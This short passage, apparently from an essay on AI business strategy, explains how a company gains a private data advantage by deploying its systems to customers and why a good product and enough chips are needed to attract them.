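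A company can also gain private data by deploying its systems, since each customer shows it problems that its rivals haven't seen. Customers keep renewing this data advantage as long as they stay and agree to share their records. To attract them, the company needs a good product and enough chips to serve them.
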